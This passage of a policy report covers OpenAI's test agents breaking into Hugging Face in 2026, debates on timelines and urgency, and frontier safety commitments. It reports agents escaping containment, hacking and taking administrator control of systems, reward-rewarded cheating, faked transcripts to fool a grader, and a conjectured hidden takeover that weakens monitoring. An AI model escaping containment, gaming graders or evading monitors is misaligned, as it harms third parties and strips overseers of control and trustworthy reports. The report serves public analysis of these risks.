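Governments responded too. On 3 August the leaders of a US House cybersecurity subcommittee asked Sam Altman for a briefing, and 15 Republican state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records. California sued the company on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, November). By mid-October the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and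 Anthropic how they contain and test their models. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

The race continued after the break-in. Capital spending kept growing, although companies had already committed much of the money. On 1 September, six days after publishing its report on the incident, OpenAI began its Navier–Stokes project with thousands of AI agents. It released Astra two days later.

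Yudkowsky was too pessimistic about what people would feel free to say. By September the leaders of four AI companies had publicly supported slowing down, and few people would now call that position eccentric. He was more accurate about joint action, because OpenAI paused alone and the companies have not slowed down together. One reason may be that nobody had agreed beforehand what an AI company's rivals should do after an incident like this, whereas people who hear a fire alarm already know they should leave the building.

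The incident also got far more attention than earlier ones that arguably deserved it. Digital Spirits lists several, including an attacker who used Claude and ChatGPT to steal hundreds of millions of records from nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026. In April, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Mythos Preview had escaped a test environment and posted on public web pages, but the details were deep in a 244-page document. Digital Spirits suggests the July break-in stood out partly because it made a good story and the company involved said it mattered. If so, the public response depends heavily on how a company presents the evidence.

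### A failure of containment or a sign of danger?

Some experts blame OpenAI more than its models. In Live Science's *No, OpenAI's model didn't go rogue when it hacked into Hugging Face*, cybersecurity professor Oli Buckley says that people created a test that rewarded reaching a goal, relaxed the usual security and underestimated the model. Lawfare, a site about law and national security, notes that OpenAI's disclosure described neither negligence nor a badly configured test environment. A story about a surprisingly powerful model also makes a company look better than a story about poor security does.

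OpenAI's own experiments partly support the critics. Running ExploitGym with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT could reduce the models' tendency to break into infrastructure more than 100-fold. The system OpenAI now uses to monitor written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* accepts that the AI was in some sense doing what OpenAI had told it to, but argues that describing the incident as anything other than a misaligned AI going rogue misses the point. OpenAI found some evidence for this view. During one of the training runs behind the main model, complex cheating became more common and the training process rewarded it. A stronger barrier would have stopped the attack without removing the tendency to cheat.

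The two explanations are compatible, and the containment failure is evidence about how capable the models are. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, told Scientific American that OpenAI's testing was "totally normal" and that the models had changed. If better models made a normal testing method unsafe, other developers' methods may be out of date too. Anthropic's and Meta's cases suggest that some were.

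It is much harder to say how far the agents were from causing a catastrophe. The incident gave people good reason to raise their estimates of what present models can do and what they will do without being told to, but little evidence about what level of capability would be catastrophic. The known damage was limited, and the agents often got in each other's way. On 12 July many of their runs ended, including those of all the main coordinators Wijk and colleagues identified, and activity against Hugging Face dropped sharply. A lasting loss of control would require agents that could keep operating after people tried to stop them.

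Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, wrote in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), that the incident felt more than 50% of the way from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. Cotra expects that by about the end of February 2027 agents will probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company. It could recruit newer models and weaken the company's monitoring, then gain control as staff handed over more of their work. Cotra knows the transcripts better than almost anyone outside OpenAI, but the 50% is an impression, since nobody has a scale for measuring progress towards a takeover, and the later steps are conjecture.

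How much the incident should change someone's mind also depends on what they expected. Someone who thought that AI agents would stay within their assignment should have learned a lot from it, while someone who already thought that agents were skilled hackers and habitual cheats might reasonably have learned little. But that second person may look unconcerned only because they were already worried, and others may mistake their calm for reassurance, as the students in the smoke-filled room may have done.

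### Signs that only insiders could see

The public learned that OpenAI's agents were responsible eight weeks after the first of them reached the internet.

| Date in 2026 | Sign | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents leaving messages and reaching the internet | A team inside OpenAI |
| 27 June | Agents probing OpenAI's research network | Staff on call, who advised that the test need not stop |
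| 5 July | Administrator-level takeover of the package service | OpenAI's incident responders |
| 16 July | Intrusion at Hugging Face | The public, though not who was behind it |
| 20 July | Link between the intrusion and OpenAI's agents | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| 21 July | The same link | The public |

Even inside OpenAI, the information did not reach everyone who needed it. In early July, the leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents did not realise how significant the message board was. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company did not know about the breach until a week after it happened. OpenAI may also have been warned earlier, as The Stack cites a Financial Times report that the company had been told its approach to training could lead to this kind of incident.

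Outsiders could not have found the danger by testing OpenAI's products. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release drove the attack, and the safeguards on its public models would have hidden much of the behaviour. Testing products will probably not reveal future warnings in time either, because developers train and test models, often with the safeguards off, before anyone else can use them.

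The public found out because the agents attacked another company. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face told users about the intrusion and said it had reported the attack to the police. It did not yet know that the attacker was someone else's test. By 19 July the agents had also gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. If they had attacked only OpenAI, it could have decided whether to tell anyone. Anthropic discovered its three cases only after it looked for them, so a warning can go unnoticed even in a company's own records.

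Cotra worries that the July break-in may be the last warning this clear, because future agents could hide their activity better and companies could cover it up. The faked transcripts and AISI's finding that models are becoming harder to monitor make it plausible that agents could hide more. But the agents in July were trying to fool a scoring program, and nobody has shown that they could have deceived a careful human investigation for long.

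Better alarms inside companies would help. On 27 June OpenAI's staff received an alert and traced it to the agents, but no rule required them to stop the test. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The change was visible in September, when unauthorised internet access led to an 11-day pause, whereas the same kind of sign in May had led to none. This supports Grace's view that people can build the alarms they need, at least within one company.

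An alarm inside a company warns the rest of the world only if the company passes it on. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they were aware while writing their report that it might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. California's lawsuit could have a similar effect, because a company that publishes a frank account of its failures gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it.

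## Does uncertainty strengthen the case for acting now?

Uncertainty about when a dangerous capability will arrive strengthens the case for acting early when protection takes time to build, the harm would be hard to undo and people would learn little by waiting. It gives much less support to early action that is expensive or likely to target the wrong danger. People who agree on a forecast can therefore still disagree about whether to act now.

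### The argument for urgency

The argument has four steps:

1. Protective measures have a lead time, so people have to start on them before the danger arrives.
2. Some of the harm would be irreversible, so nobody could learn from the first failure and do better next time.
3. Decisive evidence may come only when it is too late to put the measures in place.
4. Anyone who waits for decisive evidence therefore risks having no protection when the danger arrives.

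If a country needs three years to pass a law and train inspectors, and the first clear evidence comes one year before the danger, the country will be unprotected for two years. Some measures may not be possible at all once AI progress speeds up. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives agreements to share power and reforms of slow-moving institutions as examples. Economic protection also takes time. Governments can wait for job losses before responding, but Sarma and colleagues point out that better unemployment insurance and retraining programmes need years of legislative and administrative work.

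We might get much less warning than that. In September, Amodei worried that within 6–12 months a swarm of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet with a lasting botnet (a network of hijacked computers). The damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of AISI who is now chief scientist at the research non-profit Resolution, makes the case for the second and third steps in 80,000 Hours' *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment before superintelligence arrives* (2026). He says that developers who fail to build a more capable model get a weak model and try again, but if they fail badly enough at alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals people intend), they may not get another chance.

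Irving also doubts that experiments on today's models can settle whether alignment will fail, because those models are still worse than people in important ways. Around 2022, a team at Google DeepMind trained a model called Sparrow to answer factual questions without making racist remarks. When the team later trained it to write poetry, it still answered questions politely but would write racist poems. This is one anecdote about an old model, and Irving accepts that better models may carry good behaviour into new situations more reliably.

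*We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026), published in TIME on 3 October, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. The estimate, which Irving does not claim is precise, reflects several basic disagreements about AI's future that Irving expects to remain unresolved until it is too late to change course. Irving concludes that AI development should be paused now.

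The website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* similarly argues, in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, that people who insist on knowing the date before they act will never act in time. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard wrote a letter warning the United States about nuclear weapons. He was right that they were possible, but could not have said that the first one would be ready to test in six years.

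The example is good, but it relies on hindsight. A danger whose date is unknown could be six years away or sixty. The argument for urgency therefore needs separate evidence that the danger could plausibly come soon, such as the test results and trends in earlier sections.

The third step also applies better to some dangers than to others. Smaller computer intrusions, such as the July break-in, tend to come before larger ones, whereas the first clear proof of the danger from an engineered pandemic could be the outbreak itself.

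### Two forecasts with the same median

The spread of a forecast can matter more than its middle. Imagine two people who both see a 50% chance that a dangerous capability will arrive within ten years, but one of them is much less sure of the date. Suppose both forecasts are lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. The capability is then as likely to arrive in less than half the median time as to take more than twice as long. The chance that it arrives within t years is:

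chance = Φ(ln(t ÷ 10) ÷ s)

Here Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point, and s is the log standard deviation, which measures the spread. In this example, s is 0.5 for the more confident person and 1.0 for the other. For three years, ln(3 ÷ 10) is −1.20. Dividing by 0.5 gives −2.41, and 0.8% of the curve lies below that point. Dividing by 1.0 leaves −1.20, and 11% lies below that.

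| | Narrow forecast (s = 0.5) | Wide forecast (s = 1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrives within 3 years | 0.8% | 11% |
| Arrives within 5 years | 8% | 24% |
| Arrives within 10 years | 50% | 50% |
| Takes more than 20 years | 8% | 24% |
| Takes more than 30 years | 1.4% | 14% |
| Years until the chance reaches 10% | 5.3 | 2.8 |

Doubling the spread makes arrival within three years about 14 times as likely, even though the median stays the same. To get the same increase from the narrow forecast, the median would have to fall from ten years to about 5.5. The online post *AI risk timelines* proposes that forecasters lead with the year by which the chance reaches 10%. Here, that year would be earlier in the wider forecast, a difference the median doesn't show.

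The wide forecast also makes it much more likely that people will act far too early. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion a year, starting today. The chance of paying for it for more than thirty years before the danger arrives is about 1% with the narrow forecast and 14% with the wide one. The average amount spent before then rises from $11.3 billion to $16.5 billion.

If protection takes longer to put in place than the median forecast for the danger's arrival, more uncertainty lowers the chance that the danger arrives first. With a lead time of 15 years, that chance is 79% in the narrow forecast and 66% in the wide one. Greater uncertainty therefore adds most to the case for measures that people can finish quickly.

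People who call for urgent action often give wide ranges in their own forecasts. Irving expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, in roughly two to three years, but accepts that it could take 10–20 years. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) sets out the view of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away.

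However, someone can be very uncertain about when superintelligence will arrive and still think it unlikely to arrive soon. *The basic argument for AI safety*, an online essay, argues that any reasonable uncertainty should leave at least a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years. A commenter objected that it could arrive in any of many decades, so each should get only a small share of the probability. If it were equally likely to arrive in any of the next 50 decades, the chance within five years would be 1%, but with 500 decades it would be 0.1%. An even spread over centuries makes sense only for someone who knows nothing about the state of AI. Recent rapid progress is good reason to give the next decade more than an equal share.

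### When acting now beats waiting

An early danger is not enough to justify acting now, because waiting may save money or lead to a better plan. Compare starting a measure today with waiting a year, learning what one can and then deciding. The comparison depends on four quantities:

- **K** is the cost of the measure.
- **A** is the loss the measure would avert, if it works and is in place when the danger arrives.
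- **p** is the chance that the danger arrives in the year that waiting leaves exposed. If the measure takes two years to put in place, this is the third year from now.
- **q** is the chance that the year of waiting reveals the measure to be useless, so that nobody has to pay for it.

Waiting saves K with probability q. It loses A if the measure would have worked and the danger arrives in the exposed year, which has probability (1 − q) × p. Acting now is therefore better when:

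(1 − q) × p × A > q × K

Suppose a measure costs $10 billion, would prevent a $500 billion loss and takes two years to put in place. Suppose also that waiting a year has a 50% chance of revealing that the measure is useless.

| Forecast | Chance of arrival in the exposed year | Expected loss from waiting | Expected saving from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.7% | $1.8 billion | $5 billion |
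| Wide | 6.1% | $15 billion | $5 billion |

Both forecasters have a median of ten years, but the more confident one should wait and the less confident one should act. If waiting had more than about a 75% chance of exposing a useless measure, both should wait.

The spread of the forecast matters less for slower measures. If a measure took five years to put in place, waiting a year to start would leave the sixth year from now exposed. The danger would have a 7.1% chance of arriving that year in the narrow forecast and a 6.1% chance in the wide one, so both forecasters should start today. A long lead time can be a stronger reason to act than uncertainty.

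This simple rule leaves out some costs. Slowing AI development, for example, would have a cost every year it lasted, so the cost of starting a year sooner belongs on the right-hand side. The rule also assumes that people learn by waiting, but they might learn more by starting. For example, a government that begins inspecting AI companies will find out which inspections work.

The value of q also depends on how quickly AI changes. At the pace METR has measured since 2023, the time horizon grows about sevenfold in a year, so studies of this year's models may be weak evidence about next year's. For example, developers already had newer models by the time Hong and colleagues published their laboratory trial with novices.

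The most disputed quantity is often A, the loss a measure would avert. A large danger does not justify a measure that would barely reduce it. In *AI pause can be the best course of action*, an online essay whose author puts the risk of ruin at 70%, the key question is whether a pause would lower the risk. The essay argues that a five-year pause would be worthwhile even if it only cut the risk from 5% to 4%. Sarma and colleagues make the related point that forecasts often give the chance of an event without indicating whether a particular action would change it.

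Amodei thinks the case for a slowdown has changed since 2023, when thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a pause. He argues that models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way, so researchers would have had little to study. He compares studying those models to learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Today's models do show such behaviour, and he believes an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

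This view is convenient for someone whose company grew enormously in the years when slowing down supposedly made little sense. Still, the same pause would plausibly improve safety more now than it would have in 2023. The argument is weaker for preparations that take years. If governments had spent those years working out how to verify a slowdown, they could agree on one faster today.

### What acting too early could cost

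The most obvious drawback of slowing AI is losing the benefits of better AI. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and a long pause could mean many more such deaths.

A rough calculation can show how large this loss would have to be to outweigh the benefit of a pause. If ruin means that all of the roughly 8 billion people alive die, the five-year pause that cuts the risk of ruin from 5% to 4% saves 80 million lives on average. About 60 million people die each year. If the delayed AI would have prevented a tenth of those deaths, the pause would lead to 30 million deaths over five years and still be worthwhile. If it would have prevented a third, the pause would lead to 100 million deaths and do more harm than good.

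That comparison leaves out future generations and treats the death of a child the same as the death of a very old person. Accounting for either would favour the pause. The comparison also assumes that the pause delays the benefits by a full five years, which may be too pessimistic. Irving told 80,000 Hours that people are still far from making full use of current models, and that the economy could keep benefiting from them for ten years without new ones. But Irving said it would be "totally lying" to deny a trade-off, since stronger models can do more.

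Early rules may also target the wrong danger. For instance, a law that restricted only training compute would have missed much of the recent progress, which probably came from better data. Anthropic had to rewrite one of its biological thresholds in May. A company can make such a change in a month, but a legislature may take years to correct a law.

Sarma and colleagues describe several other costs of premature or badly designed regulation:

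- **Less competition:** Large companies can afford the cost of complying more easily than start-ups can.
- **Concentrated power:** Rules that make it harder to release open models could leave powerful AI in the hands of a few developers.
- **Weaker defences:** Restrictions could stop people from using AI to protect themselves, as Hugging Face did after the July attack.
- **Abandoned research:** Nobody can count the discoveries that people never tried to make.

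These drawbacks tend to be spread out and slow to appear, so people can easily give them too little weight compared with a vivid disaster. They may also be hard to reverse. A pause meant to be short could last for decades if voters came to see the technology as unacceptable. Irreversible harm is a reason to act early, but policymakers also have reason to be careful about adopting a policy that may be hard to undo.

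False alarms also do harm. In the wide forecast above, the danger has a 14% chance of taking more than thirty years to arrive. If people spent those years demanding emergency measures, nobody might listen to them when it came. Stating probabilities would help a little, since a danger with an 11% chance of arriving within three years will probably not arrive in that time. But the public may remember only that someone predicted a disaster.

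Some critics also worry that a small enough chance of a large enough disaster could justify anything. An essay on AI risks posted by the security expert Bruce Schneier (2023) warns that a dogmatic believer in protecting the far future would willingly sacrifice the well-being of people today to prevent a "prophesied extinction event". If the future could contain ten million billion people, then a one-in-a-billion chance of saving it is worth ten million lives on average. A government could use that number to defend almost any hardship. But someone else could just as easily claim that the same hardship had a one-in-a-billion chance of causing the extinction, and then the calculation would give no guidance.

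The objection doesn't defeat the general case for taking AI risk seriously, because the chances are not tiny. Irving's estimate is 50%, and Hinton considers 10% reasonable. The objection is much stronger against particular measures. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that people can defend every small increase in safety spending by pointing to catastrophe, unless someone also asks how much the increase would reduce the chance of one. Supporters of a measure should be able to explain how it would work and why the same money would not do more good elsewhere.

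### The case for resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer one of the best-known alternatives to urgent restrictions on AI. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world without becoming uncontrollable. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reduce their uncertainty and build resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They warn that drastic measures designed for superintelligence could make matters worse if AI is a normal technology.

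Their follow-up essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), criticises nonproliferation, the attempt to keep dangerous AI out of most people's hands, as brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. If a control on access stops 90% of attacks, 10% get through. Three independent defences that each stop only 60% of attacks would let through 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%, so several mediocre defences could protect society better than one good one. The advantage shrinks if the defences share a weakness, such as an undiscovered flaw in software they all run on.

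Narayanan and Kapoor favour building resilience now because they think governments that neglect it will later have to take extraordinary measures that are more burdensome and less effective. John Thornhill similarly warns in *Going faster will only slow AI down* (The Straits Times, 2026) that without stronger safeguards, a disaster could set off a public backlash and excessive regulation. So people who mainly fear bad regulation also have a reason to prepare early.

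Resilience works best against harms that leave society able to recover. For example, a hospital with backups can restore its records after an attack. Society could not recover from the outcome Irving fears, so how much to rely on resilience depends on how likely that outcome is.

### How much evidence is enough?

Supporters of evidence-based AI policy want governments to match their rules to what researchers can demonstrate. This doesn't have to mean waiting for people to get hurt. In their report for California, Bommasani and colleagues also count simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other industries as evidence.

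In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue that too high a standard of proof leads governments to neglect some risks systematically. They point out that tobacco and oil companies called for more evidence to delay regulation, and conclude that regulation should begin by making companies produce the evidence. The two positions are similar in that both treat evidence as something governments can go out and get. A government that demands proof but does nothing to obtain it may wait indefinitely, especially when companies hold most of the relevant information.

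In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) considers what honest sceptics should conclude for now about the view that AI will soon automate AI research, become superintelligent and then quickly transform the world. He leans towards scepticism himself, partly because extraordinary events are rare and claims about them need extraordinary evidence.

But Williams knows of no conclusive argument against the view. At most, the sceptical arguments show that its supporters are wrong about speed and scale, not about the direction in which AI is heading. Williams therefore thinks sceptics must accept that the supporters might be right, and that this possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions.

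In the lognormal example, someone who expects progress to take twice as long, with a median of 20 years and the wide spread, should still put the chance of arrival within ten years at 24%. To dismiss arrival in the next decade, a sceptic would need both to expect slower progress and to be considerably more certain about the timing.

### Where the two sides disagree

Both sides accept that nobody knows the date. They disagree mainly about four other questions:

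| Question | Acting now makes more sense if | Waiting makes more sense if |
|---|---|---|
| Could people recover from the harm? | The first serious failure could be the last | Early failures would be small enough to learn from |
| What would delaying AI cost? | Current models can provide most of the benefits for years | Each year without better AI costs many lives |
| How likely is early arrival? | AI could start improving itself rapidly within a few years | People remain a bottleneck and progress stays gradual |
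| What would waiting teach? | Little that still applies to the next models | Which measures work, and against which dangers |

The third question divides the best-known writers on each side. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, calls its disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor "paradigmatic". In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) likewise think a middle ground is hard to find. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that within 2–10 years AI will begin a cycle of self-improvement and overcome the limits that sceptics rely on.

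They do agree that a sudden break in progress would change the answer. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defends the comparison with normal technology "unless and until" such a break happens, for example because AI improves itself. The dispute is about how likely that is and whether anyone would have time to respond.

In a September post, Narayanan cited software engineering as a reason not to expect a sudden break. AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, but they still need engineers and release software only moderately faster. Narayanan expects people to keep doing the parts of research that are hard to specify, which would slow progress and help them stay in control. METR's estimate of how much AI has sped up Anthropic's progress suggests this bottleneck is weaker in AI research, though Tadepalli's lower estimate makes that less clear.

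Despite these doubts, Narayanan considers a fully automated cycle of AI research a better target for regulation than the amount of compute used in training. Such a rule would do little harm if the cycle never became possible, and it would matter a great deal if the AI Futures Project turned out to be right. Regulators would still need a way to detect the cycle inside a company before it had run for long.

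People can also answer the four questions differently for different dangers. Sarma and colleagues recommend that security policies assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being unprepared for a dangerous capability would be much worse than building the means to test for it too soon. They are more willing to let policies on jobs and training respond to observed effects, as long as the programmes are ready in advance. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), which sets out three views of AI's path, likewise says policymakers must act under uncertainty.

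Some of the disagreement would remain even if everyone accepted the same probabilities. A founder who lost a start-up to unnecessary rules would weigh the harms of regulating too much and too little differently from a family that lost someone to a preventable attack. Even with better forecasts, a society would still have to decide how much of one risk to accept to reduce the other.

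## Which measures work without knowing the date?

Some protective measures don't depend on a forecast of when the danger will come. Some of these would help whenever it came, so people can start them now. Others can be agreed on now and carried out when a model reaches a certain capability. By contrast, a law that took effect in 2030 would come too late if the danger arrived in 2028, and would burden companies for 15 years before it was needed if the danger arrived in 2045. Measures without a date still require people to know other things, such as what today's models can do or how long a safeguard takes to build.

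### How an if-then commitment works

An if-then commitment is a promise to put safeguards in place if an AI model develops a dangerous capability. People who expect that capability next year, and so expect safeguards soon, can support the same promise as people who doubt it will ever arrive and expect companies to do little more than run tests. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Anthropic built the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy around such commitments in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months.

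Karnofsky's main example concerns chemical and biological weapons:

1. The threshold is a model that can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon.
2. The ideal test would give determined novices a laboratory and the model, then compare them with a group that had no model. Nobody can let novices build a real weapon, so testers use harmless substitutes or written questions that are easier than the real task.
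3. If a model reaches the threshold, the company may offer it only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting such advice. It must also store the weights so securely that terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them.
4. A company that can't meet those conditions may not release the model or even keep it. In practice, it would probably have to pause development as its models approached the threshold.

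Anthropic acted on a commitment like this in May 2025, when it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the company's lower biological threshold. It switched on stronger safeguards, including classifiers, programs that check requests and answers and block dangerous ones. Anthropic says its policy pushed it to develop these safeguards, and it found their cost reasonable. The commitment worked in this case, but the company did not have to give up much to keep it.

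### What a commitment needs instead of a date

An if-then commitment needs a reliable test, safeguards that are ready in time and a developer willing to stop. Anthropic has found reliable testing difficult in biology, because quick tests no longer show whether a model is dangerous and laboratory studies finish too late.

Safeguards also have a lead time. If a company starts building them only when a test gives a warning, and they aren't ready when a model reaches the dangerous level, it has to stop:

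length of the halt = time needed to build the safeguards − warning time

Suppose the safeguards take 18 months to build, and the company starts when its best model reaches a third of the dangerous level, which leaves about 1.6 doublings to go. At the pace METR has measured since 2023, the company would have about seven months of warning and would then have to halt for 11 months. At the slower pace METR measured for 2019–2025, it would have ten months of warning and have to halt for eight months. The commitment protects people in both cases, but faster progress makes it harder to keep because the halt is longer.

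Starting work on safeguards earlier would shorten the halt. Karnofsky suggests that companies use their own forecasts to plan hiring and research for this work. A bad forecast would then delay the company, but people would still be safe if it kept its promise to stop.

Companies also have to recognise a threshold when they reach it. The online post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines a promise written in 2020 to pause if AI seemed deceptive or pretended to share its developers' goals. It argues that models have now done these things, or nearly done them, and that companies should pause as if they had made the promise. Anyone choosing a threshold in hindsight can pick one that models have already crossed, but the post shows how easily people get used to behaviour that would once have alarmed them.

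Sarma and colleagues doubt that governments should tie automatic responses to such thresholds. AI has passed professional examinations and beaten tests meant to last for years, but no single milestone has changed policy dramatically. They would rather officials track several indicators and reassess their plans as the evidence changes. That makes sense for a complicated law, but less so when an AI agent has just reached the internet without permission and the people on duty may have only minutes to decide.

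### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

The hardest requirement to meet is a developer willing to stop while its rivals continue. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had committed to pausing development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It had also promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other companies did, but version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that unconditional promise.

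The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks all frontier developers should do. For AI that could automate the work of leading research teams, it recommends that every developer make a strong case that nobody, even with the backing of a powerful state, could use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. But Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" these recommendations unilaterally. Its own plans include research into much stronger security and detailed records of how it develops its models. It also promises to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, as well as safety goals, which it does not treat as hard commitments.

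Anthropic still promises to delay in some situations, but only for models able to speed up AI progress roughly twofold:

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| All its close rivals have strong safety measures | Match or exceed them, and delay if necessary |
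| A rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A close rival has weak safety measures | No promise to delay |

The policy doesn't list the last situation, and none of its promises to delay covers it. This is also the situation where competition puts the most pressure on safety. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought it appropriate, but this doesn't commit the company to pausing.

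Anthropic's main reason for the change is that stopping alone could make the world less safe, because developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on the most capable models. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

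Anthropic also gives three more specific reasons. Its test results were often too ambiguous to persuade others to act, the US government had moved slowly in a political climate hostile to regulation, and some of the safeguards the company might eventually need are beyond any single company. It cites a RAND report which found that protecting model weights from the most capable state hackers is not currently possible and will probably require help from national security agencies.

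These are real problems, but every developer that thinks itself more careful than its rivals can make the same argument for continuing, and if they all do, nobody stops. The old promise was valuable because it applied even when keeping it would hurt the company. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such commitments worthless. Anthropic says it could have kept the promise on paper by defining the future safeguards loosely enough to meet easily, but chose to announce the change openly instead.

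Other companies' promises were weak even before this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the written policies of 12 developers on 65 criteria, drawn mostly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest score, 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best policy on each criterion would have scored 54%. Most policies used phrases like "may consider" for major decisions such as pausing, which makes them hard to enforce. The scores depend on the researchers' judgement and cover what companies wrote rather than what they did.

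California can fine a large developer up to $1 million if the developer violates its own policy. At its reported July revenue, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. The fine may also give companies a reason to write policies that are hard to violate.

### OpenAI's safety cases

OpenAI has moved towards making its teams justify continuing, as well as requiring action when a test reveals danger. Its *Preparedness Framework* already required adequate safeguards before releasing any model at the High level and while developing any model at the Critical level. An internal group advises on these safeguards, the company's leaders can reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework.

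The next month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to write structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally these would be safety cases, evidence-based arguments about a system's risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called safety cases an aspiration because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

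OpenAI's rules of 18 November, *Managing frontier AI risk*, introduced safety cases and required one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. A central system can also stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. This would help no matter how soon a dangerous capability arrived, but only if someone noticed the problem and gave the order. In June, OpenAI's staff traced an alert to the agents but let the test continue.

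Safety cases matter most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose tests leave a 20% chance that a model could do serious harm. A company that acts only when a model has probably crossed a threshold would carry on, while a company that has to show the chance is below 1% would stop. The stricter rule is much safer if the danger is nearer than expected, but if the danger is far away, the rule takes up time and staff and may delay useful models that were harmless.

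A developer can argue that a model is unable to do serious harm, that safeguards would stop it, or that it is unlikely to try. The first argument fails as models improve, and the other two get harder to support as models become harder to monitor. OpenAI still writes and judges its own arguments. Its review will protect the public only if the reviewers can delay a valuable model and the company's leaders don't overrule them.

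### Preparing for many kinds of crisis

Governments can prepare without deciding which AI disaster is most likely. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) applies a method from defence and emergency planning. Planners imagine a wide range of crises and look for capabilities that would help in many of them. A "capability" here is something a government can do, such as shutting down a model or coordinating several agencies.

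Britain's experience with COVID-19 shows why this may work better than preparing for the most likely disaster. Influenza topped the country's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but Britain's preparations did not allow for a virus that people without symptoms could spread. An AI crisis might differ just as much from the one officials expect.

Officials can plan for an unreleased model copying itself to rented computers, for example, without estimating when, or whether, this will happen. They can work out who would detect it, which agency would take charge, and whether that agency could legally order the computers' owner to shut the model down.

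Mengesha and colleagues sketched scenarios involving biology, computer intrusion, loss of control and the concentration of power. They varied features such as whether anyone intended the harm, because a poorly chosen set can distort the results. Of 15 scenarios used for US emergency planning, for example, 12 involved terrorism. For each of their own scenarios, they asked whether an ability would be useful, whether a government could improvise it in time and whether something else could replace it. They also rated how well it would work and what harm it might do to others.

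In a small trial, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every strategy considered. The exception was a strategy that counted only abilities likely to change the course of a crisis. Mobilising institutions was likely to do this in 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing a model already in use.

They also judged that governments would need to prepare in advance all but one of the 13 abilities they rated. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of these abilities at once. If each had an independent 90% chance of working, the chance that all 12 would work would be 0.9¹², or about 28%.

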